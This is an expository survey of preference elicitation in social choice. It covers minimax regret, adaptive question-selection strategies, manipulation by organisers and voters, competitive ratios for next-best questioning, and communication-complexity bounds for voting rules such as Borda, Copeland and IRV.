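The procedure can count the options of each kind instead of writing out these rankings. When x is above y and the scoring rule has uneven steps, it also tries every way of dividing the free options, from all above x to all below y. Under veto, for instance, they should all go below y so that y isn't last.

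### Running times

Sorting the options on one ballot takes O(m) steps. Repeating this for n ballots and about m² pairs of options takes O(nm³) steps, which is the bound Lu and Boutilier obtain for every scoring rule. They obtain the same bound for the egalitarian rule, which judges an option by the worst place any voter gives it.

Maximin takes O(nm⁴) time because the procedure must also try each opponent z that might give x its worst contest, as the necessary-winner test does. The main new decision is where to place z on a ballot that ranks x above y but compares z with neither. The procedure places z above x, so x loses one supporter against z and y's score falls by at most one.

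Under Bucklin, where the lowest score wins, the computation takes O(nm⁵) time. For various pairs of numbers k and k′, the procedure checks whether some completion can keep x's score above k while bringing y's down to k′ or less. Some ballots can serve both aims at once, some can serve only one particular aim or neither, and the rest can either push x down or lift y up, but not both. Ballots in this last group are interchangeable, so the procedure only has to count whether there are enough of them to meet both aims.

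With ten policies and 10,000 voters, nm³ is ten million, nm⁴ is 100 million and nm⁵ is a billion, all manageable for a computer. With 100 policies, nm⁵ is 100 trillion, so Bucklin requires a lot of computation.

### Zero regret means the winner is settled

An option x has a max regret of zero exactly when it is a necessary co-winner. If its max regret is zero, no rival outscores it in any completion, so it always has the top score, possibly tied. Conversely, if x has the top score in every completion, its regret is zero in each one, so its max regret is zero. Max regret is never negative, so minimax regret is zero exactly when a necessary co-winner exists.

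For example, Voter 4's late ballot of A, B, C made A a necessary co-winner and lowered B's largest lead over A from 3 to 0.

Because of this equivalence, any method for computing max regret can also determine whether x is a necessary co-winner, so computing max regret is at least as hard as the co-winner problem. Since that problem is coNP-complete for Copeland and ranked pairs, minimax regret is intractable for both rules unless P equals NP.

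Xia and Conitzer's proof for Copeland reuses the puzzle from their Borda proof, in which k trios must cover 3k people without overlapping. Two options, w and c, start tied for first, and c can get ahead only by beating a third option, d, which requires moving c above d on k ballots. Each of these ballots stands for one trio and ranks w above c, and d above the options that represent the trio's three people. Moving c above d therefore also puts w above those three options. If w gains on the same person's option twice, it wins that contest too and ties with c again. Hence c can win alone only if the k trios don't overlap. The difficulty arises because one change to a ballot affects several majority contests at once.

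### When the safest option cannot win

Under some rules and ballots, the option with the smallest max regret is always a possible winner. For example, if everyone votes by plurality and has either named a favourite or said nothing, this is the option with the most votes so far, and it would win if the silent voters all supported it. But the option with the smallest max regret is not always a possible winner under other rules. Lu and Boutilier give a counterexample under 2-approval, where each voter's top two options get a point each.

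A version with 401 voters and five options has three groups:

- 100 voters have a and b as their top two.
- 100 voters have c and b as their top two.
- 201 voters have said only that a is above d, d is above b, c is above e, and e is above b.

In the last group, every ballot has four options above b, so b gets exactly 200 points in every completion. Each of those ballots must also have a or c in first place. At least one of the two therefore tops 101 or more of them, which takes it to at least 201 points. So b always loses, if only by a single point. Yet it has the smallest max regret:

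| Option | Lowest score | Highest score | Can it win? | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 301 | Yes | 201 |
| b | 200 | 200 | No | 101 |
| c | 100 | 301 | Yes | 201 |
| d | 0 | 201 | No | 301 |
| e | 0 | 201 | No | 301 |

If the group chooses a, all 201 open ballots might turn out to have c and e on top, leaving a with 100 points and c with 301.

Lu and Boutilier don't see this as a problem. They consider b a compromise candidate with a much better guaranteed score, and think that picking any possible winner without checking its max regret could lead to a choice far from the best. A group that insists on a possible winner can still use max regret to choose among the possible winners.

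One argument against choosing b is that the group has adopted 2-approval and knows, before counting another ballot, that 2-approval would never elect b. Supporters of a and of c could both correctly complain that the chosen option lost. Whether b's lower worst-case regret outweighs this objection depends on how the open ballots are likely to fall. Suppose they will all go the same way, with even chances of a and d on top or c and e on top. Choosing a then gives a regret of either 0 or 201 points, 100.5 on average, while choosing b gives a regret of 101 for certain. Choosing b looks sensible here because it avoids the risk of a 201-point regret and adds only half a point to the average.

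Now suppose that each of the 201 voters is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of a, c, d and e that fit what they have said, independently of the others. Options a and c are each in the top two in five of the six rankings, so each has an expected score of about 267 points, and their scores will usually be close. The average regret is about 3 points for choosing a and about 71 for choosing b. Option b is a poor choice here, and it minimizes max regret only because max regret doesn't depend on how likely the completions are.

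### How likely is the worst case?

*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) describes regret methods as interpreting missing information in the most pessimistic way, and contrasts them with approaches that assume the missing comparisons are spread uniformly. In the five-voter example, A's three-point loss and B's four-point loss each occur in only one of the 18 completions. A group that has a probability for each completion can instead use expected regret, the average of Regret(x, v) weighted by the probability of v. If all 18 completions are equally likely, A's expected regret is 11/18 of a point and B's is 17/18. A is again the better choice, but its expected regret is far smaller than its worst-case regret of three points.

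In *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models*, Lu and Boutilier simulated groups of 100 voters who ranked ten options at random and revealed only their top two. In 97 of 100 groups, the option with the smallest max regret scored within half a point per voter of the true Borda winner, out of a possible nine. They also divided 5,000 real rankings of ten kinds of sushi into groups of 100, and the option with the smallest max regret was almost always the true winner.

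These results are a good reason not to read max regret as a forecast, but they are weaker evidence that the worst case can be ignored. Every voter in the experiments revealed a top-k list, and all the rankings in the simulation came from a single distribution. A company whose survey reached mostly enthusiasts has no lists from the users who stayed silent and no assurance that their preferences follow the same distribution. Expected regret would help the company only if it had a trustworthy probability model of those users, whereas max regret needs no such model. Lu and Boutilier focus on max regret for its guarantees but allow that expected regret may suit some settings better, especially those with lower stakes.

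### What the points mean

Under max regret, a six-point shortfall is worse than a three-point one, so the rule's score has to measure something the group values. Lu and Boutilier interpret scores as a kind of societal utility or degree of acceptance, and they require the rule to have a "natural" score. Without this requirement, any rule could be given an artificial score that awards one point to each winner and zero to every other option. Every option that isn't a necessary co-winner would then have a max regret of 1, so policies A, B and C would tie even though C can't win.

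Borda's own score is natural in that it counts how many times a voter prefers a policy to another one. Choosing A therefore guarantees that the winner has at most three more of these preferences in its favour than A does. The score doesn't measure how strongly voters hold their preferences, and guarantees about their actual utilities need different methods. A group that adopted Borda because it wanted to count such preferences can accept this measure, but a group that adopted it for another reason, such as familiarity, has less reason to care whether the worst-case regret is three points or four.

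Comparing regret across rules is harder still. Under plurality, the max regrets of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 4, but A's figure of 1 isn't three times as good as its Borda figure of 3. Regret is measured in first places under plurality, positions in a ranking under Bucklin, and contests under Copeland. Dividing by the largest possible regret puts the figures on a common scale, making A's regret 20% under plurality and 30% under Borda, but the two percentages still refer to different things. Plurality's regret falls to zero once everyone has named a favourite, because the rule ignores everything else on the ballot. Regret is best used only to compare options under a rule that has already been chosen.

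The guarantee also applies only to a particular list of options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of outcomes doesn't generally transfer to another. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, D, after the five voters have answered. D might be everyone's favourite. Its largest possible leads over A on the five ballots are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so A's max regret rises from 3 to 10.

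### Steering the choice by choosing the questions

Dey (2017), in *Manipulative Elicitation*, found a weakness that doesn't arise with complete ballots: whoever decides which comparisons to collect can influence the result without anyone lying. In his example, voters use plurality, one voter's favourite is w and everyone else's is x. The organiser asks each voter only about the options they rank below w. With 100 voters, w is then sure of one first place and might have all 100, while x might have none. The max regret of w is 98 and that of every other option is 100, so w is chosen, although x has 99 first places. (Dey's text gives w a regret of n−1, where the definition gives n−2, but the outcome is the same.)

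Dey proves that an organiser who knows the full rankings can do this for any option that doesn't have the worst possible score, under maximin, Copeland and every scoring rule. Under Borda with three or more options, a single comparison is enough. Before any voter has stated a preference, all the options tie with a max regret of n(m−1). If one voter then says that w is above some other option, w's max regret falls by one and the others' stay the same.

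He proposes requiring a minimum number of ballots that compare each pair of options. Finding a successful manipulation then becomes NP-complete for scoring rules such as plurality and Borda, and for maximin and Copeland. This offers only limited protection, because NP-completeness describes only the worst case.

A limit on regret protects the group better. In the example, w wins with a max regret of 98 out of a possible 100, so the group has almost no guarantee. If the group refuses to act until some option's max regret is below a limit fixed in advance, the organiser can still influence which acceptable option it picks, but can't make it pick one that falls short of the true winner by more than the limit. As long as the answers are honest, this holds no matter who selected the questions, because max regret covers every completion, including the true one.

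## Deciding which question to ask next

If every option's max regret is still above the limit the group has set, the organisers need to ask more questions, and they can choose which ones. They ask one voter one question, add the answer and whatever it implies to that voter's ballot, and recalculate the max regrets. They repeat this until the smallest max regret is within the limit, or until it is zero if they want the true winner.

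With the five voters and three default policies, A has the smallest max regret, 3, because B could finish three points ahead of it. Suppose the organisers ask voter 4, who has said nothing so far, to compare A and B. If voter 4 prefers A, B's largest possible lead falls to zero, so A is a necessary co-winner and the organisers can stop asking questions. If voter 4 prefers B, A's max regret stays at 3 but B's drops from 4 to 1, and the recommendation moves to B.

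In that second case, one more question is enough, which is whether voter 5 prefers A or B. If voter 5 prefers B, then B wins outright. If voter 5 prefers A, voter 5's ranking must be A, B, C, and A at least ties with B however voter 4 ranks C. So two comparisons always settle this vote, while learning both voters' full rankings could take five.

The choice of question matters. If the organisers had asked voter 4 about B and C instead, one answer would have lowered the smallest max regret only to 2, and the other would have left it at 3.

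### Aiming at the strongest rival

Lu and Boutilier turn this into a general method, the current solution strategy. At each step, take the option x with the smallest max regret and the rival y that could beat it by the most. The max regret of x can't fall unless some answer reduces y's possible lead, so the strategy looks for questions that could do that. Under Borda, the best question for a voter depends on what the voter has already said about x and y:

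- If the voter hasn't compared them, ask for that comparison. An answer in favour of x turns a ballot that might have put y far ahead into one that puts x ahead.
- If the voter prefers y, the worst completion puts as many options as possible between y and x. Ask whether x is better than one of these options, or whether one of them is better than y. A "yes" moves that option out of the gap, along with any others that the voter's earlier answers tie to it.
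- If the voter prefers x, the worst completion keeps other options out of the gap. Ask about one that might belong there, such as an option that the voter ranks below x but hasn't compared with y.

For each voter, the strategy finds the question whose most favourable answer would help x most against y. It then picks the voter whose answer could help x the most.

The same idea works when the only permitted question is "What is your next favourite?" Suppose there are ten options and a voter has named two. If neither is x or y, the next answer could reduce y's possible lead over x by eight points, because x might come third instead of last. If the voter has named y but not x, the answer could reduce the lead by at most seven points. If the voter has named x but not y, it could reduce the lead by at most one point, and if the voter has named both, it can't reduce the lead at all. The strategy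 therefore tends to question voters who haven't yet named x.

Lu and Boutilier prove that the strategy never asks a question whose answer is already known and always reaches a winner if it keeps going. If it ran out of useful questions, every ballot would fix the places of both x and y, so their scores would be exact. If y's score were higher, y would beat x in every completion and would have a smaller max regret than x, which contradicts the choice of x. So x must have a max regret of zero.

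The proof does not establish how soon this happens, and the strategy can miss the better question because it judges questions by their most favourable answers. At the start of the example, it gives the same rating to asking voter 4 and asking voter 5 to compare A and B, because either voter's preference for A would reduce B's possible lead by three points. But if the answer is B, the smallest max regret is 1 after asking voter 4 and 2 after asking voter 5. Considering the unfavourable answer as well would have broken the tie in favour of voter 4.

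### How many questions this saves

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy under Borda on two sets of real rankings. One was the set of 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other came from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election, where 3,662 people ranked all 12 candidates. The researchers had the full rankings and revealed only what each question asked for.

They compared the strategy with two simpler methods. One picks a voter and an open question at random. The other picks the question that is sure to reveal the most new comparisons, whether or not they bear on who wins. For next-best questions, this means asking everyone for a favourite, then everyone for a second choice, and so on. The table gives the average number of questions per voter before the winner was certain:

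| Method | Sushi, comparisons | Sushi, next-best | Irish, comparisons | Irish, next-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solution strategy | 11.82 | 3.40 | 18.57 | 5.47 |
| Most new comparisons | 20.64 | 4.18 | 31.82 | 6.91 |
| Random | 20.63 | 5.50 | 31.22 | 8.38 |
| Full ranking | 25 | 9 | 33 | 11 |

When voters compared pairs of candidates, choosing questions to gain the most new information did no better than choosing them at random. On the Irish ballots, both methods needed almost as many comparisons as sorting all 12 candidates for every voter. Most of the information gathered was about candidates who were never going to win.

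The savings are larger if the group accepts an approximate answer. On the Irish data, the strategy reduced max regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.82 comparisons per voter. The random method needed 24.03 for the same reduction and the information-seeking method 25.77. With 12 candidates, max regret starts at 11 points per voter, so at 18% the chosen candidate is guaranteed to be within about two points per voter of the true winner. Accepting that much error saved more than two-thirds of the comparisons needed for certainty.

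These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The Irish rankings come from the one voter in twelve who filled in the whole ballot, and every simulated voter replied. A real organiser might work out that asking a particular person to compare two policies would be most useful, but that person might not reply.

The strategy could also be slow, because it uses all earlier answers to choose each question. The computation took only milliseconds, but people take longer to answer. If 1,000 people took ten seconds over each comparison and the organisers waited for every answer before choosing the next question, 11.82 comparisons per person would take about 33 hours.

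Lu and Boutilier's strategy also needed fewer comparisons when voters agreed more closely. They tested it on artificial electorates of 100 voters and 20 options, generated from a Mallows model, which starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they order differently. When the rankings were close to uniformly random, the strategy had to collect nearly all of every ranking. Lu and Boutilier cite evidence that real preferences are not uniformly random, and their own two datasets support this. But those datasets cover sushi preferences and a parliamentary election, so they provide little evidence about how closely the users of an AI assistant agree.

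### Asking everyone in rounds

*Practical voting rules with partial information* (Kalech, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes an older method that avoids most of the waiting by asking everybody at once. Each voter names a favourite, then a second choice, and so on. After each round, the organisers compute every option's lowest and highest possible score and discard any option that can no longer win. They stop when every remaining option is guaranteed to win.

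In one of their examples, three voters rank four options under Borda:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | R, Q, P, S |
| 2 | Q, S, R, P |
| 3 | P, Q, R, S |

After the first round, P, Q and R could each finish with 3 to 7 points. In the second round, voters 1 and 3 name Q and voter 2 names S. Q then has exactly 7 points, P and R can get at most 5, and S at most 4, so Q wins and nobody has to give a third choice.

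When each ballot lists a voter's favourites in order, comparing score ranges detects every settled outcome. One unlisted option can take the next place while another takes the last, so a rival's best score and an option's worst score can always occur together. On general partial ballots, the comparison can miss a settled outcome.

Kalech and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups choosing among 50 meeting times and on film ratings from Netflix's prediction contest. It reduced communication by 35% on average. The reduction fell from 45% to 25% as groups grew from four people to 30, and ranged from 18% to 52% depending on the pattern of preferences. When people scored the meeting times on a fixed scale, groups with similar tastes finished soonest. Groups of three camps, each with its own preferred time of day, took longer than groups whose members had random preferences. That is discouraging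 for contested questions about AI behaviour, where camps are more likely than random disagreement.

A faster version stops after a fixed number of rounds, keeps the few options with the best guaranteed scores, and asks everyone only about those. It cut communication by up to 90% and usually found an option that scored close to the true winner, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two voters rank five options P, R, S, T, Q, two rank them Q, S, R, T, P, and the fifth ranks them T, P, Q, R, S. Under Borda, P and R tie for first with 11 points and T is last with 8. After one round, only P, Q and T have any first places. If the organisers keep those three and count Borda points among them alone, T wins with 6 points to P's 5 and Q's 4. The lowest-scoring option wins because the method discarded R and S, which four of the five voters ranked above it. Kalech and colleagues expect this only when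 scores are very close, as they are here, but a group that used the fast version wouldn't know whether it was in such a case. It could find out by calculating max regret.

### Judging a method with hindsight

The average number of questions a method saves depends on which electorates are used in the test. The worst-case number makes a careful method look as bad as a careless one, because under most rules some electorates force any method to collect nearly all the preferences. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, instead compare the number of questions a method asks with the fewest that could have settled the vote in the same electorate. A method is therefore not penalized for asking many questions when the vote was too close to settle with fewer.

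They allow only next-best questions. For a set of rankings I, let OPT(I) be the smallest number of answers that would prove who won, chosen by someone who already knows all the rankings. Let A(I) be the number that a method A asks for when it has to learn the rankings as it goes. The competitive ratio of A is the largest value of

A(I) / OPT(I)

over all sets of rankings, with any number of voters. In the example with options P, Q, R and S, asking in rounds took six answers. Five would have been enough, because Q still wins if voter 2 names only a favourite: Q has 7 points and no rival can get more than 6. So the ratio on that profile is 6/5.

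For plurality, the best possible ratio is 2. Asking everyone for a favourite takes n questions, and any proof needs at least n/2 answers, since otherwise more than half the voters would not have been asked and could all favour some other option. To see why no method does better, suppose there are 101 voters, and the first 50 people the organisers ask name a, while the next 49 name b. After these 99 questions, b could still win if the last two people favour it, so the organisers cannot stop yet. If one of those two favours a, then a has 51 first places, and those 51 answers alone would have proved that it won.

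Under k-approval with k of at least 2, the best ratio is k, and the simplest method, asking everyone for their top k, again achieves it. Shah and Yu show that any proof of the winner takes at least n answers, so the nk answers this method collects are at most k times the minimum. In the hard cases, the winner is first on all but one of the ballots, so in hindsight n−1 first choices provide most of the proof. But a rival is in k-th place on nearly every ballot, and the organisers can't confirm the result until they find the two ballots where it isn't in the top k, which may be the last ones they reach.

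### Borda and the voters who have nothing to add

Borda needs a better method than plain rounds. Suppose there are 101 voters and 20 options. Fifty voters rank a first and b second, 50 rank b first and a second, and the last voter ranks a 19th and b 20th. After two rounds, only a and b can win, and they are tied on the first 100 ballots, so the last voter decides the result. But plain rounds continue for all 101 voters down to their 19th choice, which takes 1,919 answers.

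Shah and Yu's remedy, LevelPruning, stops questioning anyone who has already named every option that might still win. The method goes as follows:

1. Ask every remaining voter for their next favourite.
2. Work out each option's lowest and highest possible score, and discard any option whose highest score is below another option's lowest.
3. Release the voters who have already listed all the surviving options.
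4. Repeat until there are no voters left to ask. The organisers then know every survivor's exact score, and the survivors are the winners.

In the example, the first 100 voters leave after two answers each, and the last voter gives 19, for a total of 219.

Pruning doesn't always help this much. Shah and Yu prove that LevelPruning's ratio for Borda grows no faster than m^(2/3), and that on some electorates it grows at least as fast as √m. A second method guarantees a ratio that grows no faster than √m. The OpenAI model GPT-5.6-Sol derived this result by itself from the earlier version of the paper.

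The second method uses the winner's average place on the ballots. The organisers first check whether any option has an average place of 1, then 2 or better, then 4 or better, doubling the target each time until it reaches about √m. For a target of g, everyone names their top 2g options. Only a few options can fit near the top of the ballots, so at most 2g−1 can still meet the target. The organisers take each of these in turn and question voters who haven't named it, until they know its exact average place or can rule it out. If any option meets the target, the best of them is the winner. If none meets even the last target, the organisers collect the full rankings.

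The work up to target g is at most 5ng² answers. The hindsight minimum also rises as the winner's average place, r, gets worse. A rival that nobody has mentioned could still be first on every ballot, and each answer lowers its best possible score by at most one point, so bringing it down to the winner's score takes at least n(r−1) answers. The method's work grows with r² and the hindsight minimum grows with r, so their ratio also grows with r. Stopping the doubling at √m keeps this ratio to order √m.

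The exact guarantee is 20√m for five or more options. Under Borda, collecting full rankings never requires more than m times the hindsight minimum, so the guarantee is an improvement only when there are more than 400 options. Most committees and elections have fewer, but Shah and Yu point out that people on deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh may be voting on thousands of statements.

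No method can guarantee a ratio below 3 for Borda. If 200 voters rank three options a, b, c and another 100 rank them b, c, a, then a and b tie on 400 points each. Changing one ballot can make a win by a single point. If the organisers reach that ballot last, they need everyone's first and second choices, 600 answers in all. In hindsight, 202 are enough: the first choices of the 200 people who favour a, and two more answers to limit the other options' scores. It is an open question whether any method achieves a constant ratio for Borda regardless of the number of options.

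### Rules that elect the Condorcet winner

Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, including Copeland and maximin, has a ratio of order m, which is as bad as collecting full rankings. In Shah and Yu's construction, slightly fewer than half the voters rank w first, and nearly all the others rank w and a rival c in the last two places. Four voters in special positions make w beat every option except c. Whether w also beats c depends on two voters in the second group who rank w above c. Nobody can identify those two until the voters have named nearly all the other options.

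With 1,000 voters and ten options, any method may have to collect at least 4,464 answers, even though 553 would have been enough to prove that option w won. Those 553 are 499 first choices from w's supporters and nine answers from each of six other voters.

| Rule | Best ratio that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 |
| k-approval, k of 2 or more | k |
| Veto | m−1 |
| Borda | Between 3 and order √m |
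| Copeland, maximin and every other rule that elects the Condorcet winner | Order m |

A high ratio isn't in itself a reason to reject a rule, because the benchmark is someone who knows in advance which six people out of 1,000 will decide the outcome. A group that asks eight times as many questions as that person may still have asked no more than it had to, given what it knew. But the table does show that under Copeland or maximin, a group can't count on settling an easy case with few questions.

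Finding the smallest set of ballots that settles an election is hard even for an organiser who has correctly guessed every ballot. In Conitzer and Sandholm's model, the organiser collects whole ballots, and deciding whether some k of them would settle the result is NP-complete under approval voting, Borda, Copeland and maximin. Under approval voting, suppose each ballot in one group approves w and three other options. If the organiser collects two of these ballots that approve the same rival, w's lead over that rival may be one point too small, so the organiser has to find ballots whose other three options don't overlap. Plurality is again easy because the organiser can collect the winner's votes first.

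### Tests on real rankings

Real electorates are easier cases than these constructions. Shah and Yu ran LevelPruning on more than 7,000 sets of complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and used integer programming to find the hindsight minimum for each. The median ratio was typically close to 2 and did not clearly rise with the number of options. It was slightly lower for Borda and slightly higher for veto. Copeland and maximin did about as well as the other rules, despite their poor guarantees.

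Pruning saved noticeably more under Borda than under Copeland or maximin. It saved nothing under k-approval, where any option could still be in k-th place on the ballots that don't yet list it, so the organisers can hardly ever release anyone early.

LevelPruning also differs from the ideal by questioning most voters to about the same depth. Under Copeland and maximin, the shortest proof tends to use a few answers from each of the winner's supporters and none from people who rank the winner low. This is because a supporter who names the winner early places it above everything not yet mentioned. An organiser with a good guess about who supports what could use it to ask fewer questions. A wrong guess would only lead to extra questions, because the final proof doesn't depend on the guess.

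PrefLib's complete rankings come from people who were able and willing to rank everything. The test therefore shows that questioning in rounds stops at about the right time when everyone answers, but it doesn't cover electorates where most people give one answer and leave.

### Questions that give away other people's answers

When each question depends on earlier answers, a voter can infer something about those answers from the question they are asked. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which this leads a voter who would otherwise answer honestly to answer dishonestly.

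Two people vote by approval on options a, b and c, and a random draw breaks ties. The first person approves either a and b or b and c, with equal chances. The second values a at 1, b at 3/4 and c at 0. Honesty here means approving everything worth at least 1/2, so the second person should approve a and b. The table gives what that person can expect from honesty and from approving only a:

| The first person approves | Second person approves a and b | Second person approves only a |
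|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7/8 | 1 |
| b and c | 3/4 | 7/12 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On an ordinary ballot, the second person doesn't know how the first person voted and does better by voting honestly. Suppose instead that the organisers ask about one option at a time, in the order that finishes soonest on average. They first ask the first person about a. If the answer is yes, they next ask the second person about a. If it is no, the second person's first question is about b. So a second person who is asked about a first knows that the first person approved it, and does better by withholding approval from b.

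In another of their examples, voters submit whole ballots, and the third person needs to know only whether they are being asked second or third. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that this gives people who answer late an unfair advantage, and that a voting rule that works well on honest ballots may choose badly on dishonest ones. The danger is greater if the organisers publish running totals. Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, in *Lie on the fly*, study voters who manipulate the result while the organisers are still collecting partial preferences.

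The current solution strategy is vulnerable to this problem because it tends to ask voters to compare the leading option with its main rival. Suppose voter 4's true ranking is B, A, C. The organisers ask voter 4 to compare A and B, which suggests that these are the two contenders. Voter 5 then reports a preference for A, and the organisers ask voter 4 to compare A and C to find out whether A wins alone or ties. If voter 4 answers honestly, A wins by 8 points to 7, but if voter 4 claims to prefer C, A and B tie on 7 points and B, voter 4's favourite, may win the tie-break.

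Conitzer and Sandholm respond by restricting the questions. They call a questioning policy "nondivulging" if the next question to a voter depends only on that voter's own earlier answers. Other voters' answers may affect whether the question is asked, but not its content. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if voters learn nothing beyond their own questions, such a policy creates no new opportunities to vote strategically, because each voter could write down in advance an answer to every possible question, and that list amounts to an ordinary ballot. Any incentives to lie on an ordinary ballot remain.

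The restriction rules out comparisons aimed at the current leader and its rival, which produced the largest savings. But next-best questions satisfy it automatically, because the next question is always the same. The rounds of Kalech and colleagues, both of Shah and Yu's methods and the next-best version of the current solution strategy therefore all meet the restriction. Keeping everything else secret is harder. Conitzer and Sandholm note that people at least know when a question reaches them, and may guess from the time how many others have already answered.

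### Who chooses the questions

The organisers can also cheat, by collecting only the comparisons that suit the option they favour. A limit on acceptable regret prevents the worst of the manipulation that Dey described, and asking until regret reaches zero prevents all of it, because the result is then the true winner. If the limit is above zero, several options may come within it at different times, and the order of the questions determines which does so first. Dey's remedy, a minimum number of ballots for each pair of options, works best if the organisers don't set the minimums themselves. He suggests drawing them from a probability distribution.

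Asking next-best questions doesn't remove this danger, because the organisers still choose whom to ask. In Dey's plurality example, w has a single supporter. If the organisers ask only that supporter for a favourite, w again has the smallest max regret.

Putting the same next-best question to everyone, round by round, protects against both kinds of manipulation. Voters can't learn anything from a question they were bound to get, as long as the organisers publish no results between rounds. And if the organisers announce the regret limit in advance and stop only at the end of a round, they can't choose whose answers count. In Lu and Boutilier's tests, going through the voters in turn took 23% more answers than the current solution strategy on the sushi rankings and 26% more on the Irish ones. Finishing the last round would add a little to that. For a company that has to convince its users that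 it didn't steer the result, this protection is worth asking each of them an extra question or two.

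## How many bits each voting rule needs in the worst case

Well-chosen questions save effort in most electorates, but in some the organisers must ask many, and the number depends on the voting rule. With 1,000 options, ten yes-or-no answers from each voter are always enough to decide a plurality vote. Under Borda, some electorates require thousands of answers per voter, whichever questions the organisers choose. Proving this requires reasoning about every possible series of questions, which is the subject of communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science.

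### Counting bits

A communication protocol is a plan for questioning voters until their answers determine the winner. Each question may depend on all earlier answers, and voters reply in bits, where one bit is a single yes or no. A protocol's worst-case total is the number of bits voters send in the electorate that requires the most. The communication complexity of a voting rule is the lowest worst-case total of any protocol for that rule.

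Comparing two options takes one bit. Naming one of m options takes log₂ m bits, rounded up, so naming one of 1,000 takes ten. A full ranking takes log₂(m!) bits, or about 8,500 for 1,000 options. The organisers can always ask everyone for a full ranking, so a rule that uses only rankings never needs more than on the order of nm log₂ m bits from n voters.

The measure counts only what voters send, not the organisers' questions. According to de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, this is because the burden of communication falls on the voters, while the organiser is typically a computer. They consider this burden more relevant in practice than computing time, because voters who face too many questions may give up or answer carelessly. The measure ignores how long voters wait between questions and how hard each question is to answer.

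### Proving that no protocol can do better

Describing one protocol is enough to set an upper limit on a rule's cost. A lower limit has to cover every protocol, including those that nobody has invented yet. The usual tool is a fooling set, a collection of complete profiles with two properties:

- The rule elects the same option, w, in every profile.
- For any two of the profiles, there is a mixture in which w loses. A mixture takes each voter's ranking from one profile or the other.

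If a fooling set contains F profiles, every protocol needs at least log F bits in the worst case. Service and Adams (2012), in *Communication Complexity of Approximating Voting Rules*, prove a slightly more general version by counting. If a protocol always used fewer than log F bits, there would be fewer than F possible sequences of answers, so two of the profiles, P and Q, would produce the same sequence. The mixture of P and Q would then produce that sequence too, because the first voter to answer gives the same reply whether their ranking comes from P or from Q, so the next question is also the same, and so on to the end. The organisers would therefore elect w, as they would for P, even though w loses in the mixture.

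De Panafieu and his co-authors illustrate the method with six voters who choose among three options by IRV. When options tie for the fewest first-place votes, the one that comes last alphabetically is eliminated.

| Voter | Profile P | Profile Q | P with voter 4's ballot from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
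| 4 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 5 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 6 | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Winner | A | A | C |

In P, each option has two first places, and C is eliminated on the tie-break. Its votes split between A and B, which tie at three each. B is then eliminated on the tie-break, so A wins. Q contains the same six ballots in a different order, so A wins there too. In the mixture, B has only one first place, so it drops out. Its vote goes to C, which wins by four votes to two.

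The fooling set consists of all the ways to distribute P's six ballots among the six voters. Two pairs of ballots are identical, so there are 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180 of them. Any two distinct arrangements differ on some voter's ballot, and swapping in that one ballot is enough to make A lose:

- If the voter's two favourites differ, start from the arrangement in which the favourite is earlier in the alphabet, and take this voter's ballot from the other. The earlier favourite is left with one first place and drops out. If it was A, then A has lost already. If it was B, its remaining vote goes to C, which wins.
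- If the favourites are the same, the two ballots must be C, A, B and C, B, A. Start from the arrangement where this voter has C, A, B, and change it to C, B, A. Now both of C's votes go to B when C drops out, and B beats A by four to two.

Since log₂ 180 is about 7.5, no protocol can always settle this vote with fewer than eight bits. A simple protocol uses 14 bits. Each voter names a favourite in two bits, then the two voters whose favourite is eliminated use one bit each to say which remaining option they prefer. The most efficient protocol therefore needs between eight and 14 bits, compared with 18 if every voter sends a full ranking in three bits.

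### Four classes of rules

*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) applies this approach to eleven rules. It gives a protocol and a lower bound for each, and the two have the same order of growth for every rule except IRV and maximin. With the later result for IRV, the rules fall into four classes. The last two columns of the table give each class's order of growth per voter, leaving out constant factors.

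| Rule | Bits in the worst case | Per voter, 10 options | Per voter, 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | Order n log m | 3 | 10 |
| IRV | Order n(log m)² | 11 | 100 |
| Approval, Bucklin, knockout | Order nm | 10 | 1,000 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | Order nm log m | 22 | 8,500 |

Plurality needs only each voter's favourite. A runoff needs one more bit per voter, for their preference between the two finalists. Approval voting needs a yes or no from each voter on each option. A knockout (also called a voting tree) among m options has m−1 matches, each of which needs one bit from every voter.

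Conitzer and Sandholm's protocol for Bucklin needs fewer than 2m bits from each voter, even though the rule depends on how far down the ballots an option must go to collect a majority. The protocol finds that depth by repeated halving. Each voter first marks which options are in the top half of their ranking, using one bit for each of the m options. If a majority have the same option in their top half, the voters next mark which of their top-half options are in the top quarter. Otherwise, they mark which of their bottom-half options are in the third quarter. Each round halves the number of options in question, so the bits each voter sends add up to at most m + m/2 + m/4 and so on.

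Borda has no such shortcut, as a fooling-set argument shows. The argument uses profiles in which the voters are divided into pairs. In each pair, one voter ranks w first and the other m−1 options in any order, and their partner has the reverse ranking. Every option gets m−1 points from each pair, so they all tie, and w wins if the tie-break favours it. There are (m−1)! possible orders for each pair. If two of these profiles differ on some pair, we can mix them by replacing one partner's ballot in the first profile with the same voter's ballot from the second. The pair's ballots are then no longer exact reverses, so some option gets more than m−1 points from them while w still gets m−1, and w loses. With three options, the ballots w, a, b and b, a, w give every option two points, but w, a, b and a, b, w give option a three points.

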